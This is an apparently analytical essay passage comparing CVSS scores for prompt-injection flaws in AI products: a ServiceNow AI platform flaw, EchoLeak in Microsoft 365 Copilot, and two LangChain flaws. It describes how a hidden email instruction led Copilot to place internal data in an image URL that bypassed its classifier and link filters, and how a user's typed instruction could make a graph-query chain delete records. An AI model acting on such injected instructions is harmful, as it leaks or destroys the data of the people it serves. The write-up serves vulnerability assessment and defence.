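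CVE-2025-12420 also scores 9.3, but for different reasons. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, published it on 12 January 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). The flaw could let someone with no account impersonate a user of ServiceNow's AI platform and do whatever that user was allowed to do. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists a vector with all six losses High, which scores 10.0 in FIRST's table. The published score is 9.3 because ServiceNow also set Exploit Maturity, a Threat metric that FIRST leaves to customers, to Proof-of-Concept (E:P). The other 9.3 is a Base score, with no such reduction.

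ServiceNow's record doesn't name any system outside the platform that would be harmed. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-12420* gives the flaw a version 3 score of 9.8, with sub-scores of 5.9 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability. Those are the highest values the formula allows when Scope is Unchanged, so whoever produced that score judged that the damage stayed within the platform. The public description supports that reading more than ServiceNow's own reading. ServiceNow may well know of connected systems that an impersonator could reach, but a customer can't tell from the record which ones to check.

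## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, scored 9.3 and 7.5

CVE-2025-32711 was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (Critical) and NVD rated it 7.5 (High), both under the same version of CVSS. An outsider could send an employee an email and receive the firm's internal data in return, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack resembles the one on the mail assistant, but here a single vendor supplies the assistant, the mailbox and the document store, so the boundary between them is harder to place.

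Researchers at the startup Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that they spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but more problems turned up in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, date the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

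Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers didn't need to do anything, because it had changed Copilot on its own servers. The two scores therefore didn't affect anyone's patching schedule, but they show how two experienced scorers treated the same attack.

### From the email to the outsider's server

Before answering a question, Copilot searches the employee's material through Microsoft Graph, an interface to the firm's data in Microsoft's cloud. If the search picked up the outsider's email, the hidden instruction reached the language model along with the internal documents. The model then put internal data into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded that address automatically through a Teams service that Microsoft trusted, and the service passed the data to the outsider.

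| Component | Part in the attack | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's mailbox | Received the email | The firm decides who reads it, but anyone can send to it |
| Files, chats and mail behind Microsoft Graph | Supplied internal data | The firm, through the employee's permissions |
| Copilot and its language model | Put the data into an answer | Only the firm's employees can ask questions |
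| Employee's browser | Sent a request containing the data | The browser's own rules, plus Microsoft's list of permitted sites |
| A Microsoft Teams service | Forwarded the request | Microsoft |
| Outside server | Received the data | The outsider |

In Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched through Graph, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

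### Two vectors, 1.8 points apart

GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives both vectors, which begin with the same string:

`CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`

Microsoft's vector ends with `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`, and NVD's ends with `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`. They differ only on Scope and integrity. Exploitability is 3.887 in both, and the rest of the calculation follows the version 3.1 formulas:

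```
NVD
ISS    = 0.56
Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
Score  = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5

Microsoft
ISS    = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.6568
Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
Score  = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3
```

Changing one metric at a time, starting from NVD's vector, separates the two disagreements:

| Change to NVD's vector | Before rounding | Score | Severity |
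|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |
| Integrity Low | 8.10 | 8.2 | High |
| Scope Changed | 8.51 | 8.6 | High |
| Both (Microsoft's vector) | 9.29 | 9.3 | Critical |

Neither change alone makes the flaw Critical. Before rounding, the integrity loss adds 0.62 to the score and the Scope change adds 1.03. Together they add 1.81 rather than 1.65, because the formula for Scope Changed also gives the integrity loss more weight.

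Microsoft's Low rating for integrity is the better supported of the two. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and the outsider controlled part of what Copilot wrote and could make it omit the malicious email from its list of sources. That loss is limited, much like the false bank details in the mail assistant's answer. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* claims a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", which would be High as a CVSS rating and would raise Microsoft's score to 10.0. But the attack as Aim describes it copies data and doesn't alter stored files. Low integrity with Scope Unchanged gives 8.2, which neither scorer published.

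Microsoft's vector also has three Temporal values: no working exploit (E:U), an official fix (RL:O) and a confirmed report (RC:C). These multiply the Base score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, which lowers it to 8.1. E:U was hard to defend once Aim had published its attack. Replacing it with Proof-of-Concept would raise the score to 8.4, but GCVE's copy of the record still has E:U.

CISA added its SSVC values on 14 June, listing the flaw as automatable, with no known exploitation and "total" technical impact. It rated the technical impact "partial" for the Slack connector, which also leaked data. "Total" is accurate only if it refers to the contents of the model's context rather than everything the firm stores with Microsoft, so the SSVC values don't settle the boundary question either.

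### One tenant or several components

Microsoft's record gives no reason for setting Scope to Changed. The argument for Unchanged is that the stolen data was under the same authority as Copilot. Each firm has a tenant, its own part of Microsoft's cloud, where it decides which employees may open which messages and files. Copilot works within those permissions, and Reddy and Gujral describe it as able to read the emails and files that the employee can read. FIRST puts a web application and its database in one security scope if they share credentials, and Copilot's use of the employee's permissions is similar.

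The data left the tenant, but that alone doesn't change Scope, because every leak puts data in the wrong hands. NVD gives EchoLeak the same vector that FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the web server that reveals its administrator's password, and Scope is Unchanged in both.

FIRST's test is whether different authorities govern the components. Microsoft could reply that Copilot, the mailbox and the file stores are separate components. The exception for a component that serves only one other doesn't apply, because employees also use the mailbox and the file stores without Copilot. Microsoft would still have to show that the mailbox or a file store has an authority separate from the one that governs Copilot, and their shared permissions suggest otherwise.

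Microsoft has a better argument for setting Scope to Changed if the affected component is the employee's browser. FIRST sets Scope to Changed when a flaw in a web application affects visitors' browsers, and its examples include cross-site scripting and URL redirection. EchoLeak made the employee's browser send a request that an outsider had designed. CVSS 3.1 records only the worse loss from either side of the boundary, so Copilot's own High loss of confidentiality would then go into the Scope Changed formula. A small effect on the browser would therefore add about a point to the score, even though the leak happened in Copilot.

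The effect on the browser was probably too small to count as a Scope change. The browser loaded an image and, as far as Aim's report shows, ran none of the outsider's code. FIRST tells analysts to leave Scope Unchanged if the effect on other components is negligible, although it gives that advice for routers, firewalls and similar services. The case for counting the Teams service is even weaker, because it only forwarded a request and lost nothing of its own.

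Unchanged fits the public evidence better. Microsoft may know of an internal boundary that the attack crossed, but it hasn't named one. Vendors benefit from drawing boundaries that lower their scores, but Microsoft's choice raised its score.

### What Aim means by scope

Aim calls EchoLeak an "LLM Scope Violation", where "Scope" does not refer to the CVSS metric of that name. Ravia says such a violation occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia bases this definition on the principle of least privilege, which holds that nothing should have more access than it needs. An email from outside the firm has low privilege, so it shouldn't be able to direct what happens to internal documents.

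Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program, in this case Copilot, to open protected files for it. Copilot had permission to read the data, so the violation was that it acted on the email's instructions. Goldman instead describes the term as a model going beyond the data it is "authorized or intended to handle". That description is closer to CVSS Scope but fits EchoLeak less well, because the employee's permissions covered the files.

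CVSS Scope depends on security authorities, and no security authority separated the email from the documents inside the model's context. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". An LLM Scope Violation can therefore occur within one security authority, as it did when the mail assistant leaked its private database. CVSS Scope can also change without an LLM Scope Violation, as when an ordinary bug lets a program escape from a virtual machine.

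Aim coined the term because "prompt injection", Ravia argues, is too broad to guide defences. Ravia compares it to "stack overflow", a narrower term than "buffer overflow" that engineers needed to develop a specific protection. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. None of those three conditions requires a second security authority.

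Reddy and Gujral propose a hard separation between outside content and internal data in the model's prompt. If separate software enforced this division and a flaw let an email through, an analyst could name the boundary the attack had crossed, and Scope Changed would be easier to justify. Labels that instruct the model to distrust outside text wouldn't be enough, because the model might not follow them.

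### NVD's standard objection

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares NVD's and Microsoft's values for 40 flaws, including EchoLeak. NVD accepted six of Microsoft's eight values for EchoLeak and gave reasons for rejecting the other two. It rejected the integrity value because it had identified no impact on integrity. On Scope, it wrote: "Unclear if Scope change occurs. No identification of security boundaries being crossed."

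NVD also uses that sentence for products other than Copilot. Microsoft marked 13 of the 40 flaws as Scope Changed, and NVD reset 12 of them to Unchanged in exactly the same words. NIST also used the sentence for CVE-2020-9045, a flaw from 2020, and for the HCL and Nozomi flaws. It appears to be a preset reason that analysts select when a description names no boundary.

The public description of EchoLeak is a single sentence: command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. An analyst couldn't identify a boundary from that. Aim's report, which named the components, had been public for five weeks, but the part of the CVE record that links to Aim was updated on 4 August, after NVD's comparison, so the analyst may never have seen the report.

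NVD accepts some Scope changes. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/04/2025* (2025) also covers 40 flaws. GitHub had marked 12 as Changed, and NVD reset seven of those but moved seven others from Unchanged to Changed. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) covers a security firm that reports flaws in machine-learning software, and there NVD reset one of three. Neither report includes EchoLeak. GitHub's records may describe flaws in more detail, which would give analysts more chance to find a boundary, but the samples are too small to settle that.

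Changing Scope to Unchanged doesn't always lower the score. For CVE-2025-21355, another Microsoft flaw, NVD made that change but raised integrity and availability from None to High because the description listed "no limiting factors". The score rose from 8.6 to 9.8. For EchoLeak, NVD lowered integrity to None, probably because the description mentions only disclosure. A vendor's wording of one sentence can therefore determine whether NVD assumes the worst about a loss or scores it as None.

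### Two values that nobody disputed

Microsoft and NVD agreed that the attack needs no user interaction (UI:N) and has low complexity (AC:L). Both values are open to question, and changing either could shift the score by more than a point.

| Change | Microsoft's score | NVD's score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| User interaction required (UI:R) | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| High attack complexity (AC:H) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
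| Both | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Aim's description of EchoLeak as "zero-click" supports UI:N, and is accurate in that the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the employee does have to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the outsider sends the email, the employee later asks Copilot for information, and the answer leads to the leak. They assume the employee asks Copilot something at least occasionally.

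Goldman reports instead that Copilot scans mail in the background, which would make UI:N correct if the scan alone could trigger the leak. Ravia, in a more technical account, reports that Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions. Ravia's account is stronger evidence because it describes what happened in Aim's own tests.

In version 3.1, FIRST defines user interaction as Required if a user must take some action before the attack can work, and None if the attack can succeed "solely at the will of the attacker." The definition makes no exception for routine actions, so UI:R is the better value, even though a scorer could argue for None because employees with Copilot will use it anyway and the outsider only has to wait. Combined with Scope Unchanged and Low integrity, UI:R gives 7.1.

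NVD might not have accepted UI:R, though. In its comparison with Microsoft, it changed Required to None for six other flaws, giving the reason "User Interaction not identified". EchoLeak's one-sentence description doesn't mention a user either.

Version 4.0 makes the choice easier, because Passive (UI:P) fits EchoLeak as it fitted the mail assistant. FIRST's examples of Passive include visiting a website where an attacker has already planted malicious content. An employee who asks Copilot an ordinary question, unaware that the answer will draw on an outsider's email, is in much the same position.

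Attack complexity is harder to judge because Copilot had defences. Microsoft used a classifier to catch hidden instructions, removed outside links from answers and restricted where the page could load images from. EchoLeak got past all three. The attack also depended on chance, because Copilot had to retrieve the email and the model had to follow the instructions in it.

Under version 3.1, attack complexity is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's default defences, so Aim's three months of research don't raise the complexity. Microsoft ran Copilot as a hosted service, presumably with the same filters for every customer, so an email that got past them once would probably do so again.

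The argument for rating attack complexity High comes from FIRST's guide to version 4.0, which says version 3.1 gave the same penalty for evading security techniques as for winning a race condition. If evading memory protections made an attack High, evading three filters could also. NVD would probably have disagreed. It changed High to Low for five other Microsoft flaws because it had found no race condition, no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic, and its reasons didn't mention filters or models that don't follow the attacker's instructions.

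Version 3.1 doesn't define how often an attack must work to count as repeatable. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Even a low rate could be enough. If the attack worked on 5% of questions, independently of one another, an employee who asked 50 questions would have a 92% chance of triggering it at least once. Unpredictability also makes such attacks harder to block. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to do so failed partly "because AI is so unpredictable".

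In version 4.0, Attack Complexity covers only the evasion of defences, and FIRST says it doesn't depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. High fits EchoLeak because, according to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a plainly worded instruction. A scorer could still argue for Low because one email could work against many firms, and FIRST describes Low as needing no "target-specific circumvention". But FIRST's examples of High include getting past data execution prevention, a standard memory protection that isn't specific to one target either.

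The role of chance in the attack belongs under Attack Requirements. The model's random refusals fit awkwardly there, as they did for the mail assistant. Retrieval fits better, because the attack works only if the employee's question leads Copilot to the email. The firm's settings might matter too. Aim Labs says firms could configure Copilot to ignore outside email, but Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. This disagreement doesn't affect the Base score, because FIRST tells analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration.

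Neither Microsoft nor NVD has published a version 4.0 score on the record. With UI:P, AC:H, a High loss of confidentiality and a Low loss of integrity, all within Copilot's own system, EchoLeak falls into a set whose top score is 6.1, or Medium. Setting Attack Requirements to Present wouldn't lower that score, because version 4.0 treats High Attack Complexity, Present Attack Requirements, or both as the same level. A Low loss in the browser wouldn't raise it. Keeping UI:N and AC:L would put EchoLeak in a set whose top score is 8.8. Changing the two values that Microsoft and NVD agreed on can therefore move the version 4.0 score by 2.7 points, more than the 1.8-point difference between their published scores.

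## Two LangChain flaws and the question of which component is at fault

Microsoft and NVD disagreed about how far EchoLeak's damage spread, but they agreed on which product had the flaw. With software libraries, that can be unclear too. LangChain is an open-source library of ready-made parts that developers use to build LLM-integrated applications. LangChain's *Security policy* describes many integrations with file systems, databases and online services. The developer chooses which parts to use, supplies the passwords and writes the code that connects the parts. If an attack succeeds, the fault could lie in the library, in the developer's code or in the permissions the developer granted.

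CVE-2024-8309 has a severity score of 4.9 or 9.8, depending on who scored it. CVE-2025-46059 has a score of 9.8, but LangChain says the most serious damage came from code it didn't write.

### A question that can empty the database

CVE-2024-8309 is a flaw in GraphCypherQAChain, a LangChain component that answers questions about a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. The chain gives the user's question to a language model, which writes a query in Cypher, a language for such databases. The chain then runs the query and uses the result to answer. A user who types the right instruction instead of a question can get the model to write a query that deletes records or fetches data the user shouldn't see. This is direct rather than indirect prompt injection, because the attacker gives the instruction to the model directly.

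According to the official record, MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), an attacker could steal or change data, delete all of it, and reach the data of other tenants, the separate customers of a shared application. huntr, the bug-bounty platform that LangChain used for its open-source projects in 2024, issued the record as CNA and scored the flaw 4.9 on 29 October. Red Hat gave it the same score a day later, and NVD gave it 9.8 on 1 November (OpenCVE, 2024).

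| Metric | huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Local (0.55) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack Complexity | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges Required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User Interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | Low for each (0.22) | High for each (0.56) |

The formulas for Scope Unchanged give the results below. NVD's is the highest they allow, because NVD chose the worst value for every other metric:

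```
huntr
ISS            = 1 − 0.78³ = 0.5254
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.5254 = 3.373
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.437
Score          = 3.373 + 1.437 = 4.81, rounded up to 4.9

NVD
Impact         = 5.873
Exploitability = 3.887
Score          = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
```

Impact and exploitability, the two halves of the formula, each account for about 2.5 points of the gap. Intruder, a vulnerability-scanning company, publishes sub-scores that show the same split: 3.4 versus 5.9 for impact, and 1.4 versus 3.9 for exploitability.

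An attack vector of Local seems strange for a flaw that a stranger might exploit by typing into a website. If huntr treated the website and LangChain as separate components, FIRST's rule for data that one component passes to another could explain the choice.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* says analysts should score a flaw in a library for the reasonable worst case. Its example is a library that converts images. Some programs would reasonably accept images from strangers over a network and pass them to the library unchecked, so the analyst should choose Network as the attack vector. Using a question-answering chain in a program that accepts questions from strangers is at least as plausible.

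huntr labelled its vector version 3.0, and the library rule was new in 3.1. The older version also let analysts take certain configuration settings into account when they rated Attack Complexity, so huntr may have chosen High because the attack needs a database account with broad rights. FIRST removed that wording from 3.1 and told analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration, provided it is a reasonable one. High could also reflect the model's unpredictability, which was arguable for EchoLeak too.

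huntr's Low losses are harder to defend, because its own description has the attacker deleting all the data. NVD's High losses fit that description better, except for availability. The record calls the deletion a denial of service, but FIRST says that availability concerns the operation of a service and not the availability of its data. In FIRST's example, an attacker who deletes all the files in a web service's directory harms only integrity, because the service still runs. With availability set to None and NVD's other values kept, the score is 9.1. High Attack Complexity would bring it down to 7.4. I­n either case the flaw scores well above 4.9.

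CISA's SSVC assessment is closer to huntr's view, rating the attack as not automatable and its technical impact as "partial". The "partial" rating may only mean that emptying a database doesn't give an attacker control of LangChain, in which case it too would depend on which software the analyst is assessing.

### Other tenants' data

Both scorers left Scope Unchanged, although, according to the record, the attack can reach other tenants' data. FIRST's shared-credentials rule supports their choice. The chain logs in to the database with whatever account the developer gave it, and a query can reach another tenant's data only if that account could already read it. The boundary between tenants existed only in the application, so the database handled the query as an ordinary request from an authorised client.

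If the developer had instead given each tenant a separate database account, and the chain had used the account of the tenant making the request, the database would have refused the query. The case for Scope Changed would be stronger if several unrelated programs kept their data in the same database and the chain logged in as the database administrator, but the record doesn't describe such an arrangement.

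Scope Changed would have had little effect on either score:

```
huntr: 1.08 × (3.733 + 1.437) = 5.58, rounded up to 5.6
NVD:   1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.73, capped at 10.0
```

huntr's score would still be Medium and NVD's still Critical. The other tenants matter more to the confidentiality rating, because FIRST counts only the access that an attacker gains. In an application where every user may ask about everything in the database, an attacker who reads it all has gained nothing, and confidentiality should be None. If integrity is then the only High loss, NVD's other values give 7.5. The 9.1 therefore depends on the database holding something that the person asking had no right to see, such as another tenant's records.

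### Whether a written warning can be a boundary

Red Hat rates the flaw Low, even though its own CVSS score of 4.9 is Medium. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* gives two reasons for the rating: an attacker needs an exposed endpoint that accepts users' input, and the class had "explicit documentation requiring appropriate RBAC control". Role-based access control (RBAC) gives each account only the rights its role needs.

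The point about the endpoint is weak, since the chain exists to take questions from users. The argument from the documentation is more serious. FIRST tells analysts not to assume unreasonable configurations, including those that conflict with documented guidance. A written instruction can therefore lower a CVSS score even though it is not a security control.

LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database*, a guide for the JavaScript edition, tells developers to keep database permissions "scoped as narrowly as possible" for the application's needs. A developer who connects the chain as an administrator just to save time ignores that advice. But FIRST's example of an unreasonable configuration is a non-default setting that the vendor says nobody should use. LangChain's advice is looser because it depends on what the application needs. A firm whose staff update records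 through chat, for example, has to give the chain permission to write.

Following the advice wouldn't remove the flaw either, since the same guide says that narrow permissions will "mitigate though not eliminate" the risk. With a read-only account, an attacker can't delete anything but can still read whatever the account can read. With NVD's exploitability values and a High loss of confidentiality as the only impact, the flaw scores 7.5. The documentation might justify leaving out the integrity loss, but it doesn't justify a Low rating.

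The documentation is not a trust boundary either, because it doesn't check anyone's permission. In its warning, LangChain asks the developer to set up a boundary inside the database, which the database then enforces. If the developer doesn't set one up, the attack has no boundary to cross in the database, so Scope stays Unchanged.

Treating warnings as boundaries would also let a vendor lower the score of almost any flaw by adding a sentence to its manual, without making the application any safer.

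According to LangChain's *GraphCypherQAChain*, developers who use the class must now opt in to acknowledge that the chain can make dangerous requests. This is a stronger warning than a paragraph in a manual because software enforces it, but the software checks only that the developer has agreed, not what an attacker's query does. Every working application has to opt in, so a scorer can't dismiss that configuration as unreasonable.

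Documentation is more useful to analysts when it identifies the enforced boundaries. In *docs*, a proposed addition to LangChain's code repository, Kennedy (2026) sets out a threat model for langchain-core, the library's central package, with six trust boundaries and six threats. On Intigriti, a platform for reporting flaws, LangChain points researchers to similar files in some of its repositories. Such a file could overcome NVD's usual objection that nobody has identified a boundary. But the files also list risks that LangChain has already accepted, so an analyst should read them as LangChain's position and check them against the code.

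### Who gave CVE-2025-46059 its 9.8

The second flaw concerns GmailToolkit, which connects an agent to a Gmail account. This attack is indirect because the instruction arrives in an email. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) says that a crafted message lets an attacker run arbitrary code and compromise the application. The entry is tagged "disputed" and includes the supplier's objection that the code execution came from "user-written code that does not adhere to the LangChain security practices".

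MITRE issued this record without a score. CISA supplied the 9.8, using the same vector that NVD chose for the database flaw, and labelled the attack automatable with "total" technical impact. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), the description appeared at 14:45 on 29 July 2025 and the score by 15:15. CISA probably had little information beyond the two-sentence description and the pages it linked to.

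The supplier's objection was added to the record on 3 August. CISA last updated its part on 29 July, so its 9.8 score doesn't reflect the dispute. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) marks the record as disputed and lists no NVD score.

Other sites have made it less clear where the score came from. Red Hat's comparison table lists the 9.8 under "cve.org". In *Security Vulnerability*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a user asking for a fix attributes the high severity to NVD. GitHub's *GHSA-3G6X-VQ45-V2JV* (2025) rates the flaw critical, and its description doesn't mention the dispute. Researchers have since used the record in a risk model.

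A "disputed" tag can't change a score, because CVSS has no metric for doubt about whether a product is at fault. Analysts are expected to identify the vulnerable component before they score it. If LangChain is right, the 9.8 may be an accurate score for somebody else's application, and changing any one of its eight values wouldn't fix the problem.

### Red Hat's different answer

In *CVE-2025-46059*, Red Hat gives the flaw its own score of 8.3 and describes the result as code execution "in the context of the running Python application".

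| Metric | CISA | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction | Network, Low, None, None | Network, Low, None, None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High for each | Low for each |
| Score | 9.8 | 8.3 |

Red Hat judged that the damage spreads further than CISA thought but is less serious. Scope Changed adds a full point to Red Hat's score, since the same vector with Scope Unchanged scores 7.3. Red Hat doesn't say which boundary the damage crosses. It may have been thinking of the Gmail account, because Google controls access to it, or of the machine that runs the Python application.

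Red Hat's Low ratings for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability are hard to reconcile with arbitrary code execution. An attacker who can run any code inside an application can normally read whatever the application reads, change its data and shut it down. Rating all three losses High, with Scope Changed, would give a score of 10.0. Low ratings would suit an application in a tightly limited sandbox, but Red Hat doesn't say that it assumed one.

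Red Hat also treated LangChain's documentation differently in the two cases. For the database flaw, it treated the written guidance as a reason to rate the severity Low. For the Gmail flaw, it rated the severity Important and said that no mitigation met its standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. Timing may explain some of this difference, because Red Hat's internal tracking entry, *CVE-2025-46059 langchain-core* (2025), was last modified on 30 July, four days before the supplier's objection appeared.

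That entry's title names langchain-core, but the supplier's reply is in the repository for langchain-community, a separate package of integrations. MITRE's record lists the affected product as "n/a". The records for the database flaw also disagree. MITRE's covers langchain before version 0.3.0, while OSV's *PYSEC-2024-115* (2024), an advisory for Python packages, lists the fixed versions as langchain 0.2.0 and langchain-community 0.3.0. OSV withdrew its advisory on 9 July 2026 without giving a reason. An owner could get a different answer depending on which database their scanner uses.

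### What the email could do

Accounts of the Gmail attack differ on the damage. According to the official description, the attacker runs code. According to the description quoted in *Security Vulnerability*, a malicious email could manipulate an agent into forwarding the victim's mail or sending messages in the victim's name. That description doesn't mention code execution.

The supplier disputes that LangChain's code was responsible, but doesn't dispute that code ran. Most likely, the original report showed an instruction from an email reaching an agent through the toolkit, and user-written code added to the agent then executing the model's output. If so, the narrower description covers only what the toolkit makes possible by itself, while the official one covers the toolkit combined with the added code.

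The two descriptions lead to different scores. Stealing mail is a High loss of confidentiality. Sending unwanted messages is arguably a Low loss of integrity, since the attacker adds to the mailbox but can't freely rewrite it. With Scope Unchanged and CISA's exploitability values, these ratings give a score of 8.2, and code execution raises it to 9.8.

Under FIRST's library rule, the analyst picks the reasonable worst case, and so must decide whether a reasonable developer would let an agent both read strangers' email and run code outside a sandbox. FIRST's glossary defines "reasonable" partly as what informed people would consider "appropriate, ordinary or usual in the circumstances". LangChain advises developers to assume that a model may use any access it has in any way its permissions allow, and recommends sandboxes and narrow permissions. The combination isn't appropriate by that advice,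 but it may well be usual, because people building agents often want them to do more than the advice permits.

An analyst could defend either 8.2 or 9.8 if the record stated the assumption behind the score, as FIRST asks where possible. CISA's entry doesn't state one, so a reader can't tell whether the score assumes a code-running tool or a flaw in the toolkit that lets an email run code directly.

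LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* uses a different test, basing the severity of open-source flaws on realistic impact in common deployments rather than theoretical worst cases. FIRST's worst case also has to be reasonable, so the two tests will often agree. They differ on dangerous setups that only a minority of developers use. FIRST would count such a setup if it were reasonable, but LangChain can leave it out for being uncommon.

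### One flaw or a chain

FIRST's guidance on chained vulnerabilities, which asks for each flaw's own score beside the chain's, offers a clearer way to record the attack. Applied to the likeliest reading of the Gmail attack, with every metric not shown set as CISA set it, that gives:

| Flaw | Attack Vector | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toolkit lets an email instruct the agent | Network | C:H, I:L | 8.2 |
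| The developer's code runs what the model writes | Local | C:H, I:H, A:H | 8.4 |
| The chain | Network | C:H, I:H, A:H | 9.8 |

The developer's code gets an Attack Vector of Local because it receives the malicious text from another component. The vector string for the whole chain is identical to CISA's. On this reading, CISA published the score for the whole chain on a record that names only one part of it.

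FIRST also lets an analyst list general types of flaw that attackers often chain with the one being scored. A record for the toolkit could have given a score of 8.2 and included a warning that the damage is greater wherever an application executes the model's output. Owners would then have known what to look for in their own code, whereas the 9.8 indicates only that LangChain has a very serious problem.

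LangChain would probably reject the first row of the table too. Under its rules on Intigriti, prompt injection isn't a vulnerability by itself, because LangChain's frameworks aren't designed to stop people from manipulating a model through its inputs. It counts only as a way to reach a flaw in the framework's code. Under those rules, the first row is an application with a dangerous feature that an email can trigger, not a chain.

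### The supplier's case and the reporter's

LangChain argues that a library is working correctly when it runs a developer's code as the developer asked. Its Intigriti rules describe this as expected behaviour and exclude flaws that originate in the developer's own code. The position predates this dispute, as LangChain's 2024 policy excluded tools from bounties and expected developers to understand the security of what they built.

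LangChain does fix flaws in its own code. Microsoft's *Case study securing AI application supply chains* (2026) describes one in langchain-core, in the functions that convert objects into storable data and back. These functions did not neutralise a reserved key in user-controlled data, so an attacker's data could be loaded as a malicious object. LangChain corrected this in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and Microsoft told organisations to update.

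Microsoft calls that flaw a classic failure to separate data from control signals. The same description fits prompt injection, but a program can reliably neutralise a reserved key, while no known filter can neutralise every instruction someone might write in an email. The description quoted on LangChain's forum attributes the problem to "insufficient input validation" in the toolkit, which implies that LangChain could fix it with better validation, though it may be unable to.

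The reporter's side still has a good argument. The toolkit passes strangers' email to a model that can act on the account, so developers who use it as intended take on that risk even if their own code is careful. LangChain could make the toolkit safer without solving prompt injection, for instance by requiring approval before a message is sent or by leaving sending off until the developer turns it on. It already requires an opt-in for the graph database chain.

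The narrower complaint is therefore stronger. If a user's code ran the model's output, LangChain seems to be right that the application is at fault for the code execution. But the mail theft needs no such code, so that argument doesn't cover it. The supplier's note addresses only the code-execution claim, and the record has no separate score for the rest.

### What an application owner should do with the score

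FIRST tells analysts to rescore each product according to how it uses the library. The Gmail flaw's scores vary widely. The table below assumes that each agent reads mail unattended, that the attack is otherwise as easy as CISA supposed, and that Scope is Unchanged.

| Application | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses LangChain but never calls GmailToolkit | None | 0.0 |
| Summarises mail and has no means of sending data out | I:L | 5.3 |
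| Reads and sends mail | C:H, I:L | 8.2 |
| Reads and sends mail, and runs code in a sandbox that holds | C:H, I:L, A:L | 8.6 |
| Reads and sends mail, and runs code on its own server | C:H, I:H, A:H | 9.8 |

The score of zero follows from FIRST's rule for programs that never call a library's faulty functions. Owners of such programs can close the alert, even if the published score is high. For everyone else, the choice of tools and permissions matters more than their LangChain version.

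If the supplier is right, the user on LangChain's forum who asked for a tentative release date shouldn't wait for a patch, because no release can repair code that the application's own developers wrote. Those developers have to find where the program executes the model's output, then remove that code or sandbox it. Deleting the Gmail toolkit wouldn't be enough if the agent also reads web pages or shared documents, because those could contain hidden instructions too.

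If the reporter is right, the agent can leak the contents of the mailbox even when the owner's code never executes anything. The owner should therefore restrict the agent's Gmail access or require a person to approve outgoing messages until LangChain changes the toolkit. An owner who closes the alert because it is marked "disputed" would miss this risk, since the recorded dispute is only about code execution.

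## Coding agents that reach shells, tokens and repositories

LangChain lets developers decide whether an agent gets a shell, but a coding agent comes with one because it has to run the code it writes. Text from a stranger can therefore lead the agent to run commands on the user's machine, which often holds credentials for other systems.

In April 2026, Google gave a rating of 10.0 to a flaw of this kind in Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the command line. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, presented the flaw that August at the Black Hat USA security conference, along with flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

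### From a stranger's text to other people's computers

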